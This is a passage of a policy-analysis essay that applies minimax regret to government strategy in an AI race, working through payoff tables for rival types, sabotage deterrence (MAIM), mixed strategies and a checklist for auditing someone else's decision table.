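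A state would begin with espionage and might then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes are among the most severe options, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they are unlikely to be necessary. The target would have trouble protecting itself, because a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

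Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already in this position and should keep it stable. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence, but don't want it to last for decades. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same danger of attack is a reason not to race.

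*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that MAIM is the default. For it to hold, each state would have to be confident that another power took superintelligence seriously, that it would escalate to stop a project, and that the attempt would either work or lead to total war. States have misjudged or ignored such threats before. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and it could become harder as AI does more of the work and error checking. The critique still favours keeping the ability to sabotage in reserve.

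This disagreement affects which strategy minimax regret selects. If the critique is right and the threat is worth less than 30 against a determined racer, the rule again selects conditional restraint. If MAIM also steadies relations with the other types, as its supporters would expect, the threat's two payoffs of 20 are too low. Once the threat is worth more than 35 against a cooperative rival and more than 30 against an opportunist, minimax regret selects the threat.

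An official could also add a row for conditional restraint backed by the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them, and that the threat gives each side leverage to demand inspections. If the threat raised the payoff of conditional restraint against a determined racer from 5 to 15 without spoiling the agreement with other rivals, the combined strategy's largest regret would be 20, and it would beat the entente even with the pure sabotage row in the table.

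### A rival that reacts

Unlike a rising sea, a rival government can change its intentions in response to what we do. If the United States raced, Chinese leaders who would have liked an agreement might decide that they could never get one and commit to racing permanently. A table that treats the rival's type as fixed could miss this.

The usual reply is that the table already includes the rival's reactions, because the columns describe how it would respond. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, apply the rule to games by using the other player's possible strategies as the states. In a game with several moves, a strategy covers what the player would do at every turn, including turns the game never reaches. The three rival types are strategies in this sense.

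The reply works only if the rival's plan is fixed before we act. Renou and Schlag stress that the states must be unrelated, so that changing the outcome in one does not affect the outcomes in the others. If our choice can change the rival's plan, the columns are no longer separate.

An official can deal with the simplest case by correcting the payoffs. The payoff of 45 for racing against a cooperative rival is based on the rival joining the race late and reluctantly. If our racing made the rival as committed as a determined racer from the start, that payoff would be 20, and the entente's would drop from 45 to 25. The largest regrets would then be 40 for racing, 35 for the entente and still 20 for conditional restraint, so the case for conditional restraint would be stronger. If hardening the rival is possible but not certain, the entente's largest regret increases only when the chance of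 hardening is above one half.

A rival that tries to predict our choice is much harder to deal with. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* offers one interpretation, in which opponents learn our choice in advance and try to maximize our regret. Minimax regret would protect us against such opponents. But a determined racer wants to win, and an opportunist wants to cheat without being caught. Neither would change its plans merely to increase our regret, so on this interpretation the rule is too cautious.

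Halpern and Pass apply the rule to the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which an airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage and each claims between $2 and $100. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, but the traveller who claimed less gets a bonus of p dollars and the other pays a penalty of p. Each traveller would like to claim a dollar less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

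With the penalty p at $2, minimax regret allows any claim from $96 to $100. If each player assumes that the other also follows the rule, a second round of elimination leaves only $97. In an experiment with members of the Game Theory Society, a claim of $97 earned the most, averaging $85.09, while a claim of $2 averaged $3.92. As the penalty grows, the rule recommends lower claims, and once p reaches $50 it recommends $2. Participants in a separate experiment also claimed less when the penalty was high. So a player who follows the rule trusts the other player only when betrayal would do little harm. Similarly, in the base table, the rule stops recommending conditional restraint once a late start against a determined racer loses more than 20 points.

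A player who knows that the other will claim $97 should claim $96, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. The same problem could arise between two governments that both used tables like this one and adopted conditional restraint. Each would then face a rival that, like the cooperative type, holds back if the other side does. If each knew this, it could gain 5 points by dropping the inspections and holding back unconditionally. But the inspections may be keeping the other side honest, so this knowledge would make the agreement less safe.

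Economists have found minimax regret useful for describing competition and bargaining. Peter Linhart and Roy Radner applied it to bargaining in 1989. In Renou and Schlag's model of price competition, firms that are unsure about their competitors charge more than their costs, which agrees with experiments and market data. The worst-case rule predicts that these firms make no profit. This suggests that people dislike missing opportunities. But a firm can change its price next week, while a government that loses an AI race may not get a second chance.

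### Using evidence about the rival's type

Suppose intelligence agencies conclude that the rival is 90 percent likely to be a determined racer and 5 percent likely to be each of the other two types. The entente then has an expected payoff of about 26, and conditional restraint has 10. Minimax regret still picks conditional restraint, because the table doesn't include the agencies' conclusion.

Minimax regret can use evidence that arrives later, such as inspectors' findings, but not what officials already know about which rival they face. TU Delft's slides recommend it to elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. But a minister who had ignored a well-supported warning would struggle to justify doing so on the grounds that her rule couldn't take it into account.

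One remedy is to restrict the probabilities that officials consider. Renou and Schlag use a version of the rule introduced by Takashi Hayashi, in which officials calculate each strategy's expected regret under every probability distribution in a chosen set, then pick the strategy whose highest expected regret is lowest. This is ordinary minimax regret if the set contains every possible distribution, and it is the same as maximising expected payoff if the set contains only one.

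The set can be built around a best guess. Suppose an official puts the probability of a determined racer at 60 percent and of each other type at 20 percent. On this estimate, the expected regret is 13 for conditional restraint and 8 for the entente. She then gives the estimate a weight of w and assumes the worst for the rest, which makes the figures

Conditional restraint: 13w + 20(1 − w)

Entente: 8w + 25(1 − w)

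The two are equal when w is one half. She should choose the entente if she trusts her estimate more than that, and conditional restraint if she trusts it less. She still has to judge how good the intelligence is, but officials regularly make such judgements, and the table can now reflect them.

### Extinction and influence on one scale

The table measures human extinction and a loss of national influence on the same scale. Some officials will think that no number of lost advantages could be as bad as extinction, and they may refuse to fill in the table.

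Officials would need the same payoffs if they used expected value or equal weights instead of minimax regret. The worst-case rule uses only the ranking of outcomes from best to worst, but the payoffs in the base table are averages that already include some risk of catastrophe, so officials would still have to estimate that risk to rank them. If officials rank the final outcomes instead, all four strategies have the same worst one, because each could end in a loss of control against at least one type of rival, if only because the rival's own project goes wrong. The worst-case rule would then give officials no basis for choosing among the strategies.

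The official doesn't need an exact figure for the harm. If a full race carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, conditional restraint is the choice whenever the harm is above 300 points. She only has to decide whether she would accept a 29 percent chance of losing control in order to turn certain defeat into victory. If she would refuse, the harm is above 300, and raising it to 3,000 or 3 million doesn't change the choice. An infinite harm would make the calculation meaningless, because every strategy carries some risk against a determined racer and she would have to subtract one infinite loss from another.

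A more serious inconsistency is that each payoff is weighted by c, the probability of losing control, while minimax regret assigns no probabilities to the rival types. A critic can fairly ask why an official who can estimate c can't also estimate how likely each rival type is. Forecasters have at least published estimates of c, but these differ too widely to fully justify the different treatment. An official who is equally unsure about both should use separate columns for a low and a high c, as in the earlier six-column table.

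### Who chooses the rows and columns

An analyst who knows how the rule works can steer its result. To favor the entente, she might add a column for a determined racer that is close to a breakthrough, so that a late start loses 25 points instead of 15. Conditional restraint would then have a largest regret of 30, and the rule would select the entente, whose largest regret would be 25.

Her opponent could add a column for a cooperative rival that reacts to any race by becoming a determined racer. The entente's largest regret would then rise to 35, and the rule would again favor conditional restraint, whose largest regret is 30. Both columns are plausible enough to defend, and there are presumably many more like them.

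Dominitz and Manski warn against both incredible certitude and the opposite error, which they call nihilism, of ignoring credible information and including fanciful states. They want decision-makers to use a realistic set of states, but admit that "realistic" is itself vague.

Other methods have the same weakness. An analyst who maximises expected payoff chooses the probabilities as well as the rows and columns. An official who argues without a table still has some list of possible rivals in mind, but nobody else can see it. A written table at least lets critics add the column they think is missing and redo the sums. They need time and access to do so, which they often lack when the evidence about the rival is secret.

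### Splitting the policy

A government can reduce its largest expected regret by mixing strategies. Suppose it chooses conditional restraint with probability 5/9 and the entente with probability 4/9. Its expected regrets are

Cooperative: 5/9 × 5 + 4/9 × 15 ≈ 9.4

Opportunistic: 5/9 × 0 + 4/9 × 25 ≈ 11.1

Determined racer: 5/9 × 20 + 4/9 × 0 ≈ 11.1

The mixture's largest expected regret is about 11, compared with 20 for conditional restraint alone. No other mixture does better, because an official who believed the rival was an opportunist with probability 4/9 and a determined racer with probability 5/9 would expect a regret of at least 11.1 from every strategy, and therefore from every mixture.

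Renou and Schlag point out that someone who minimises maximum regret behaves like someone who holds whichever belief makes the regret largest. Here, that belief assigns zero probability to a cooperative rival. A government that adopted the mixture because it had no view about the rival would act as if it had ruled out a cooperative one.

If the government really draws lots, its expected regret before the draw is at most 11.1. Afterwards it has one strategy or the other, with a possible regret of 20 or 25, and it has to explain to voters and allies why it let a random number decide. It would also have to resist drawing again if it disliked the result.

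Officials might prefer to divide the programme, placing 5/9 of the country's computing power under an agreement and using the other 4/9 to build a coalition's lead. A health ministry can divide patients between two treatments because one patient's treatment usually has little effect on another's recovery. A rival, however, would react to the whole programme, and would probably not regard a state racing with nearly half its computing power as restrained. Suppose a divided programme therefore did no better than the entente against cooperative and opportunistic rivals, and got the average of the two strategies, about 14, against a determined racer. The entente would then dominate the divided programme, whose largest regret would be 25.

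Dividing the policy over time is more promising. A coalition could hold back at first while keeping its engineers, power supplies and alliances ready, then race if inspectors found the rival racing. If the preparations reduced the loss from a late start from 15 points to 10, conditional restraint's largest regret would fall to 15. This is a new strategy and needs its own row, because its payoffs depend on how the rival interprets the preparations. They might deter an opportunist, but a cooperative rival might mistake them for the start of a race.

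### Auditing someone else's table

An official can check a finished table in an afternoon if the author supplies the payoffs as well as the regrets.

- Check that the government could carry out every row by itself. "Both sides hold back" and "win the race" are outcomes.
- Check that each column says how the rival would respond to each strategy. Look for a rival that keeps its word only when it expects inspectors to catch it.
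- Ask which serious options are missing, and whether any of them would be the best reply to one of the rivals. Add those rows and recalculate, then delete each unchosen row in turn.
- Find the cell that produces each strategy's largest regret. These few cells, and the best payoffs in their columns, decide the result, so ask for the evidence behind them first.
- Ask what probability and what harm the author used for losing control, and whether the probability covers only the risk that racing adds. Make sure that a point is worth the same in every column.
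- Apply the worst-case rule and equal weights to the same payoffs. If they disagree with minimax regret, work out how likely each rival would have to be for the choice to change.
- Write down a plausible range for each disputed payoff before calculating its switching value, and test pairs of payoffs that the same mistake could shift together.
- Ask who chose the columns and what they wanted the answer to be. Then have somebody who wants a different answer add one column, and see whether the recommendation survives.
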